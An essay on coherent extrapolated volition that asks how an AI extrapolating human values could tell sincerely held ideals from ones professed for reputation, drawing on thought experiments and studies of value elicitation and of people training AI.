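Yudkowsky says that the AI should ask whether a person wants a desire included before working out the person's volition. Suppose it asks Clara while she knows only what she knows now, and she leaves out her love of comfort. The AI then gives knowledge and time to think to a Clara who no longer cares about wine or clothes. Whatever this Clara learns, she has little reason to object to plain living.

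If the AI gives her self-knowledge first, she sees that she never wanted to live plainly, and she can choose to have her love of comfort counted. She then ends up with the opposite volition.

Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky's reasoning supports starting with knowledge. He says the AI can find out what wisdom is by asking what definition a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then asking that wiser person the same question. By the same reasoning, Clara should understand herself better before she decides which of her desires count.

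But Yudkowsky also says he would not object to letting the AI try one different order of evaluation if people's wishes fail to cohere, and give up if that fails too. This rule would favor ideals held for reputation, because people agree more in what they profess than in what they privately want. If starting with self-knowledge produced too little agreement, an order that left professed ideals intact might produce enough. He adds some protection by giving the AI only two orders to choose from and letting someone he calls the Last Judge review the outcome and stop it.

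### A town of 100 people

Suppose Clara's town has 100 people. Ninety say they want to live plainly, and the other ten openly prefer comfort. Only 30 of the ninety would want to live plainly if nobody knew how they lived.

| | If the AI reads professions | If the AI reads private wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Count in favour of plain living | 90 | 30 |
| Count against | 10 | 70 |
| Likely result | Everyone lives plainly | Those who want to live plainly do so |
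| People living as they would want to unseen | 30 | 100 |

The 100 in the last row is optimistic, because it holds only if people with different tastes can live side by side and Clara stops giving things up to impress her neighbours. Learning the true numbers might help with that, as it did for the Saudi men who had underestimated how many others supported women working. If 60 people in the town discovered that they had all been pretending, plain living would probably bring them less admiration.

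Econlib (2013) describes a similar model, in which most people support whatever is popular. When a wicked view prevails, only one in nine of its supporters holds it out of conviction, and the rest are fitting in. The members of good and bad societies in the model therefore differ little in virtue. Similarly, if Clara's town began to admire luxury, the same 60 people would start to praise it. An AI that counted the ideals people professed would then find 70 people in favour of comfort instead of ten, although nobody's private wishes had changed.

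Yudkowsky gives agreement more weight when people feel strongly or have a settled philosophy, and less when their wishes are muddled, by which he means self-contradictory. He suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. One of his examples of muddle is a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Clara praises plain living but would resent having to live plainly, so her wish looks muddled too, and an AI that noticed this would give it little weight. An AI that judged strength of feeling by how passionately people talk would give it a lot of weight.

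The 30 sincere people may feel more strongly than the other 70, and according to Arbital, a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one. But the 30 have shown only that they want to live plainly themselves. To impose plain living on everyone, they would also have to care a great deal about how their neighbours live.

### Prohibitions

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out. This precaution makes it easier for an ideal held for reputation to affect the outcome if people express it as a prohibition.

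Suppose the AI needs 80 people's agreement to bring something about and 50 to prevent something, and that it detects half of the 60 pretenders. It would then count 60 people in favour of plain living, which is too few to reorganise the town but enough to ban jewellery. Professed support for a ban is also likely to be inflated, because people win esteem by condemning things.

Yudkowsky's caution could also protect people who like jewellery. He thinks it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it, and their future selves could object to the ban if they would regret it. Much would depend on whether the AI treated the ban as preventing jewellery or as imposing a new way of life.

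The first version of the AI might not follow these rules. While revising the essay, Yudkowsky came to regard them as auxiliary, meaning that they belong to a pleasant world people might choose later and not necessarily to the AI's initial instructions. He worried that requiring too much compromise would make it hard for people to replace whatever the programmers got wrong, and he thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the instructions entirely. This makes it more important to read people's wishes correctly at the start, since 90 professions, 60 of them insincere, could not only ban jewellery but also change the rules for deciding what anyone wants.

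### Why professed ideals might win

Extrapolation works best if people use extra knowledge and time to correct their values. The computer engineer Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the vast majority of people don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning, and play status games instead. If he is right, giving people more time and intelligence could just make them better at those games. Dai adds that admitting this is bad for one's status, so people tend to ignore it. In Clara's town, anyone who said that most of the talk about plain living was for show would sound as if they were excusing their own luxuries, such as a wine cellar.

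But people can hold an ideal sincerely without reasoning about it. Many participants who lost a private coin flip honoured the result, and probably few had worked out a theory of fairness beforehand. Status contests may also change people's claims about their values more than the values themselves. If so, the contests are a serious problem for an AI that relies on those claims and a smaller one for an AI that models people's minds. If they also shape people's real values, which seems likely for at least some people who grow up with them, they are a serious problem for both.

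In *Far is Hypocritical*, Hanson uses psychologists' distinction between near mode, concrete thinking about what is close at hand, and far mode, abstract thinking about distant times, places and possibilities. He suggests that the ability to switch between the two was important in making humans hypocrites. He also says that people embrace high principles more readily in far mode because they feel less responsible for distant events.

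Asking people what kind of person they wish to be, after decades of growth in a world that does not yet exist, puts them in far mode. If Hanson is right, they will answer with high principles, just as Clara would readily agree to give up wine in 2080, and their answers will reveal little about what they would choose on an ordinary day.

Hanson qualifies the theory in *Far Idealism Puzzles*. He notes that people also care less about things that are far away, and concedes that near and far thinking cannot be the only influence on idealism. A reader replied to the post that people seem to set goals in far mode and feel urges in near mode, so far mode must do something more important than support hypocrisy. This objection is strong, because a smoker who decides in January to quit, and wants a cigarette after dinner, is thinking abstractly when he makes the plan and concretely when he breaks it.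 If the AI dismissed far-mode wishes as talk, it would favor his craving over his decision to quit.

### Reading minds instead of speeches

Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would not rely on what people profess. He imagined it using a detailed model of each person's mind, so it should be able to tell that only 30 of the 90 want what they say they want. This answers the crudest version of the worry, but the AI would still need a way to weigh what it finds. If Clara has deceived herself, her mind contains a real belief that she wants to live plainly, along with real wishes for comfort and admiration.

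The model might also be less detailed than Yudkowsky hoped. He speculates that even very rough models based on little information might predict some of what humanity wants. A rough model would probably depend heavily on what people say, because speeches are much easier to collect than private wishes.

He could also point out that the AI is supposed to take predictable regret into account. He writes that if people would object later, the rules should change now. Clara would have good reason to object, because fulfilling a reputational ideal for everybody can defeat the purpose of holding it. People mostly admire what is unusual, so if everyone in town had to live plainly, she would lose her comforts and win no admiration for it.

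This protects Clara only if the AI predicts the regret of someone who still likes comfort. The modified Clara, who has lost her taste for wine, would regret nothing. The AI therefore has to consult Clara, who would live with the result, before it changes what she cares about, or at least make only changes she would accept once she understood herself.

A person checking the AI's proposal might not catch the mistake. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build such an AI and are horrified that the future it proposes contains no glorious deaths in battle. A judge from Clara's town could be just as horrified by a future full of wine, or could approve a future of compulsory plainness because it looks like what everyone has always said they wanted.

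Yudkowsky answers people who think humanity is too rotten to extrapolate by asking what they are comparing it with. Whatever better image they have in mind came from a human brain, so the AI could find it there. Likewise, if someone finds it ugly that a whole town should be stuck with an ideal most of its people only pretend to hold, the AI could take the standard behind that judgment into account.

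The reply shows that at least one person holds the standard, but not that enough people share it. Arbital suggests a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors to determine whether they would approve or reject everyone's combined result. If they would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given power. This might stop a majority that wanted slaves, but it would be less likely to stop one that wanted everyone to live plainly, because such people could care about their neighbours and think they were doing them good.

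### Discarding ideals that people mean

An AI that distrusted all professed ideals would make the opposite mistake. Suppose that of the 30 people in Clara's town who sincerely want to live plainly, 10 manage it, while the other 20 keep giving in to comfort and wish they didn't. Suppose also that 15 of the pretenders live plainly because their neighbours would notice if they stopped.

An AI that judged people's ideals by their conduct would conclude that 25 people want a plain life. It would be wrong about 15 of them, and it would miss the 20 who want one but keep failing to live it. Yudkowsky's clause could help those 20 the most, since they want to be different and cannot manage it alone. Conduct is a poor substitute for professions, because both what people do and what they say can be for the sake of reputation.

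Which mistake does more harm depends on the ideal. When an ideal concerns only how people live their own lives, wrongly discarding it is usually less harmful than wrongly amplifying it. The 20 would go without the AI's help but could keep trying, whereas amplifying the ideal could leave 70 people living in a way they never wanted.

The balance changes when an ideal protects someone who has no say. Arbital would extrapolate only living humans, so animals would depend on what humans want for them. Arbital expects animals to be safe even if only a small part of humanity strongly opposes hurting them, because most other people would gain little from hurting them. But many people who say they care about animals also eat them. If the AI treated all these people as insincere, it might discard many of the wishes that keep animals safe. It would be better to give these people the benefit of the doubt,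 at least until the AI had a good reason to think they didn't mean what they said.

### Respecting the wish for esteem

Clara does sincerely want her neighbours to think well of her. It would be odd for an AI that serves people's wants to dismiss this one as a fault. Most people want others to respect them, and few would choose to stop caring.

Public standards are also useful. Levy argues that showing others we are respectable by their standards is one of the central roles of moral talk rather than a perversion of it. He mentions the Quaker business people of the early industrial revolution, who trusted one another because membership of the Society of Friends was an honest signal that a person would keep to its code. Clara might want to live in a town where people keep their promises partly because others are watching, even if she cares nothing for plain living. An AI that ignored every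 wish involving an audience would miss the value of such standards.

It might also model people who are hardly recognisable. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* uses the term Approval Reward for a drive connected with other people's approval, and argues that an AI without it would behave in ways that seem psychopathic to normal people. The post is about artificial minds, but a simulated Clara who no longer cared at all what others think could be just as strange, and the real Clara would have little reason to accept her advice. To find out whether Clara wants to live plainly, the AI should imagine that nobody will find out how she lives, without removing her capacity to care what others think.

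Respecting the wish for esteem is harder when the AI combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky expects wishes to cohere when they support one another, as Gandhi's love for everyone supports Martin Luther King's, and to cancel out when they conflict, as hatreds do. If Clara and her neighbours each want to be more admired than the rest, their wishes cancel out. But they all profess the same ideal to win that admiration, so their professions reinforce one another. An AI that took those professions at face value would keep an ideal most of them don't want, while dropping the wish for esteem that led them to profess it.

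## How sincere ideals could be told from reputational ones

An early test of whether an ideal depends on an audience comes from Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a gold ring, now known as the ring of Gyges, that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, murder the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a man known for his justice would behave no better if he had such a ring. He adds that if the man did refrain from stealing, other people would praise him to his face and privately think him a fool.

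Glaucon then proposes a harder test. When a just man is also famous for his justice, we can't tell whether he loves justice or the honours and gifts it brings him. So Glaucon imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who stays just even though people whip, torture and finally execute him.

Both tests remove the reward of a good reputation, but they demand a lot of willpower. Someone who would return a lost wallet on an empty street might still give in to the offer of a throne or the threat of torture. Glaucon also asks what people would do, whereas an ideal is sincere if they would want to live by it. The shepherd could take the throne and regret for the rest of his life that he took the ring.

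### Two pills

A modern version can test the wish directly. Suppose a man says "I wish I gave more", and a pharmacist offers him two pills. The first would make him give away a tenth of his income without resenting it, but nobody would ever learn where the money came from, and he would soon forget each gift. The second would leave his behaviour as it is but make everyone believe that he gives away a tenth.

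Suppose a man who professes generosity is offered two pills, a generosity pill that would make him generous and a reputation pill that would only make others think he is. If he would take the generosity pill, his ideal is sincere. If he would refuse it but gladly take the reputation pill, he probably wants only the esteem. Many people would want both. A man who can have only one and picks the reputation pill may still be sincere, because he may want to be generous but want esteem more. A better test is whether he would take the generosity pill if it were the only one available.

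The pill suits weak-willed people because they need willpower only to swallow it. The forgetting also matters, because without it a person might take the pill to enjoy thinking of himself as generous.

A refusal is harder to interpret. The person refusing may want to give 3% of his income rather than 10%, so the pharmacist should offer several doses. He may also dislike a drug changing who he is. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported that young people were much more reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they saw as fundamental to themselves than drugs that would improve other traits, such as memory. Someone who refuses the pill could still sincerely want to become generous by his own efforts.

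Because no such pill exists, someone who says "I would take it" is only professing the ideal again. The thought experiment clarifies the question, but answering it takes other evidence.

### Separating weakness from hypocrisy

The main evidence of whether the man's ideal is sincere or reputational is whether he gives when nobody can see and whether he privately wants to give more.

| | Privately wants to give more | Has no private wish to give more |
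|---|---|---|
| Gives when unseen | Sincere, and wants to go further | Usually sincere and content, but may give only from habit or guilt |
| Does not give when unseen | Usually weak-willed | Reputational, if he professes generosity |

Conduct alone does not distinguish a hypocrite from a weak-willed man, because neither gives. Asking whether they want to change can separate them, but that question alone would confuse the hypocrite with a quietly generous woman who is happy as she is, because neither wants to change.

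The labels are approximate. A man may give in private because his mother taught him to feel guilty if he didn't, and he might be glad to lose the habit. A man who wants to give more but keeps his money for his children's medicine isn't weak-willed. Someone's row also depends on the amount, since some people will give $5 in private but not $8.

The self-deceived hypocrite is the most difficult to place because, as Turner argued, his thoughts are the same as the weak-willed man's.

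### What each kind of evidence can show

Watching someone who thinks he is alone is the closest real equivalent of the ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible. It shows whether the ideal motivates him without an audience, given how much he must sacrifice in that situation. But this test would count weak-willed people as insincere even if they hold the ideal, and would count people as sincere if they behave well in private to protect their self-image.

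It is also hard to test a particular person's sincerity, because anyone who checks on him becomes an audience. Researchers avoid this problem by asking people to flip a coin in private and report the result, but the reports show only roughly how many people lied, not which ones. Only those who admit losing can be individually identified as honest.

An AI that could predict people could test, without spying on them, whether they sincerely hold their ideals. It could model what a person would do if left alone with somebody else's wallet. The test would work only if the modelled person believed he was alone, and people who have heard that an AI might model them may never fully believe that.

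People show how strongly they hold an ideal by what they would give up for it, so commitment devices are good evidence. A charity could let donors choose between an anonymous gift that sends $100 to a hospital and one that sends $80, with the other $20 paying to print the donor's name. A donor who chooses anonymity cares more about the extra $20 for the patients than about the recognition. One who chooses the printed name may still want to help, so the charity would also need to know what she gives when it prints no names. Comparing different people is harder, because a cleaner who gives up $20 may care more than a banker who gives up $500. An AI could instead compare what the same person would pay to be generous with what they would pay to seem generous.

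An offer of help reveals more about the private wish to change than a question does. Suppose the man's bank offers to set up a monthly donation that starts next year, takes one click to accept and appears on his statement under a neutral name. Accepting takes little willpower and earns no admiration. If he can afford it, has nothing against the charity and still declines every year, he probably doesn't want to give more. The quietly generous woman might decline too, so the offer is informative only alongside evidence of how people already behave.

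Showing people evidence of their own motives could expose an ideal that rests on self-deception. A researcher might show the man a record comparing what he gave to public collections with what he gave to private appeals. But people's reactions to such a record can be misleading. Clara might recognize her motive and still praise plain living. A sincere man might learn that his generosity began as a way to please his father and give it up out of embarrassment, even though he had long since come to care about it. The researcher should therefore ask each of them, after they see the record, whether they would want to live by the ideal if no one could see them, rather than whether they still profess it.

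An AI could run this test on a predicted person, but it would have to limit how much it changed her. It should stay at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, where she would readily agree with the result once she heard the explanation. If Clara would disown plain living after an hour with the record, the AI has probably learned something about her, but if it takes ten simulated years of therapy, the therapy may have given her a new view.

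An ideal that persists is not a passing fashion but, as with Fred's wish to be free of hatred, persistence is weak evidence of motive unless the audience changes. Researchers could follow people who emigrate, retire or leave a church, though people partly choose their new company, and some leave because their ideals have already changed. An AI could model Clara spending a month each among people who admire plain living, people who don't care about it and people who find it ridiculous. Her wish to live plainly would probably be reputational if it changed with the company, and probably sincere if it survived the ridicule, unless she enjoys being the odd one out. Longer stays would be less informative, because years in new company can change sincere ideals too.

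Combining tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a test passes 80% of sincere people and 30% of pretenders. In Clara's town, where 90 people profess the ideal and 30 mean it, 24 sincere people and 18 pretenders would pass, so someone who passed would have a 57% chance of being sincere. A second test with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would leave about 19 sincere people and five pretenders, raising the chance to 78%.

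But that calculation is correct only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If the 18 pretenders passed because they like to think well of themselves, they might pass any test of private conduct. Pairing a test of unseen conduct, which the weak-willed fail, with the bank's offer, which they would be expected to accept, would be more useful.

### Hard cases

People who act on an ideal in private may still be acting for an imagined audience. Suppose a woman returns a lost wallet because she imagines what her dead father would say. She seems to pass the test of acting well when nobody will know, but Adam Smith's distinction between wanting to deserve praise and wanting to receive it still applies. She may want to deserve her father's praise or only to imagine hearing it.

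Suppose a woman who finds a lost wallet imagines her father's voice telling her to return it. She then learns that he kept every wallet he ever found and would have laughed at her for returning one. If she still wants to return them, the standard is hers by now, and his voice only reminds her of it. If she is relieved and keeps the next wallet, she was being honest for his sake.

Religious believers think God always knows what they do, so they would not expect Glaucon's ring to hide them from him. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus raises this point in the *Republic* and answers that, if the poets are right, wrongdoers can win the gods over with sacrifices. A believer may be unable to say what she would want if God did not exist. She could more easily say whether she would want to be honest if God had already forgiven her for any dishonesty and would not reward her for being honest.

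Other ideals make no sense without other people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions applauding a performance and bowing in greeting, which express appreciation or respect. Applauding in an empty theatre expresses nothing to the performers. For ideals like these, the test should keep other people present but deny the person credit. Suppose a woman gives her guests a wonderful weekend, but they believe her sister arranged it. If she would still want to have done it, she cares about hospitality as well as her reputation as a hostess. Similarly, a mayor who cycles to work to encourage others has to be seen on his bicycle, but if his ideal is sincere, he should also be pleased if people take up cycling because of his rival's example.

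There may be no fact about whether some people's ideals are sincere. A sixteen-year-old boy who says he wants to be brave may never have had to choose between being brave and being thought brave. If asked to choose, he might answer differently depending on his mood or which option he heard first. But an unreliable test could also produce inconsistent answers from someone with a settled preference, so researchers would have to test him in several ways before concluding that he had none.

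Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to become could affect hundreds or millions of a person's other decisions. The AI he proposes would leave options open until people had decided, and if the uncertainty became too great, it would stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. That seems right for the boy, because a forced answer might depend on which people the AI had modelled him with first.

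### Asking people what they value

Nobody can yet model a person in this detail, so AI researchers mostly rely on what people choose and say. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

A list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same on such a list whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

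Asking people what they approve of has a different weakness, because they may approve of an ideal mainly for others. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) ran six surveys about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The surveys included 1,928 Americans in all, according to Science News Explores' *Moral dilemma could limit appeal of driverless cars*. Participants approved of these cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that would always protect their passengers.

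Participants openly admitted what they wanted for themselves, so they can't have been trying very hard to look good, even though their answers look hypocritical. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* quotes the researchers calling this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride. A man who would rather not pay tax can sincerely want to live in a country where everyone pays.

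Someone who sincerely holds an ideal but doesn't want to be the only one sacrificing for it should welcome a law that binds everyone. Bonnefon's participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but they disapproved of regulations requiring such cars and said these would make them less willing to buy a self-driving car. Some may have distrusted the government, or thought that no law should order a car to kill its owner. Others may have admired the self-sacrificing car without wanting one. An AI that took their approval to mean they wanted such cars for themselves would have misunderstood them.

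Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to get past slogans and social pressure by interviewing 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion.

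If a participant replied with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about meaningful choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then listed those things on a "values card", leaving out any that mattered only as a means to something else. Instead of "pro-choice", a card might include looking for ways to help the girl decide for herself without pushing an agenda on her.

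The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say their final values expressed what they cared about.

Excluding values that people hold only as a means to something else comes close to testing for sincerity, since someone who professes generosity to win esteem values it as a means. Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that the remaining values are somewhat difficult to invent, because people learn what to pay attention to by regularly living by a value. This should make it possible to detect someone who is repeating what he heard at a rally. A practised hypocrite would be harder to detect, because a man who has spent years being generous in front of his colleagues knows what generous people notice.

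The interview also allowed a participant to receive a card for a value he had never practised. If he could not think of a time when he had lived by the value, the chatbot could ask about someone he admired and what that person would pay attention to.

Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that the cards were accurate, because someone with a reputational ideal would be happy with a flattering card. Klingefjord and colleagues claim to protect the process only against slogans from well-meaning participants, a group that includes the self-deceived, and leave malicious participants for later work.

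Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether these people had become wiser. The researchers used their votes to build what they call a moral graph, with 100 links between 85 values. Participants may admire a change in a fictional character without wanting to make it themselves, so the graph doesn't show which changes they want to make. They were also describing how a chatbot should behave, and as with the cars, they may want things from a machine that they would not want for their own lives.

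Klingefjord and colleagues prefer their method to CEV because anyone can read the cards and trace them back to participants, while an AI's model of what people would want is opaque. That is an advantage, but the method can use only what people are able and willing to say. The chatbot might get more information by asking participants to describe a time when they acted on the value and nobody found out, though some people would make one up.

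Edelman and colleagues include this work among what they call thick models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to a person's other values. They warn that people who write freely about their values often write slogans, which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political tribe. Thick models, which they describe as "still mostly theoretical", could help an AI understand what someone means by generosity, but the AI would still have to find out whether that person wants to be generous.

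### When people know that an AI is learning from them

People may also behave differently because they know how their answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants who believed their responses would train an AI behaved differently from those who didn't, in a way that would teach the AI to make fair offers.

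*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments in more detail. Participants responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those who expected to later face the AI they were training rejected more offers of $3 or less than a control group did. These participants might have been protecting their future earnings, so in the next experiment, with 335 people, the researchers told some participants that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves.

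However, fairness cost participants little. Only one of the 24 rounds counted, and they received 5% of what they earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average.

Treiman and colleagues treat the change as a problem for AI systems that learn from human behaviour, because people who are training an AI do not act as they normally would. But if someone wants an AI to treat strangers fairly, her behaviour in training may reveal an ideal that she neglects when she plays only for money. She may also be trying to look fair. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that an AI would learn from their response. The control groups saw neither, so the experiments cannot separate a wish to teach the AI from a reaction to being watched.

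In the 2024 experiments, people who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour in a later session, even though the researchers told them no AI would learn from it. That counts somewhat against the idea that they were performing for the AI, but Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit. The researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future.

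A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports him. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. They could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting low offers and so teaching the AI to accept them. Across three experiments, they rejected unfair offers instead, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition rather than calculation. This makes a selfish plan unlikely, but the desire to look fair can also be intuitive.

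Announcing a test of sincerity would give people more reason to change their behaviour to pass it. Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the problem of designing algorithms when people change their behaviour or data to get a better result. According to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), people are more likely to adapt in this way as algorithms become more transparent, although complete secrecy can also do harm. If people knew that an AI gave more weight to ideals they acted on in private, some would start giving anonymously to impress the AI.

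The AI could reduce this temptation by acting on what each person tells it and keeping the conversation private. Suppose the man knows that if he says "I wish I gave more," the AI will set up a monthly donation from his account and nobody else will hear what he said. This is close to offering him the generosity pill, because he has little reason to say he wishes he gave more unless he means it.

This test would work less well if the AI were combining the wishes of billions of people, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because one person's answer would hardly affect the result. Someone could profess a generosity they don't want to live by and enjoy thinking well of themselves, while everyone else's answers determined whether they ever had to live by it.
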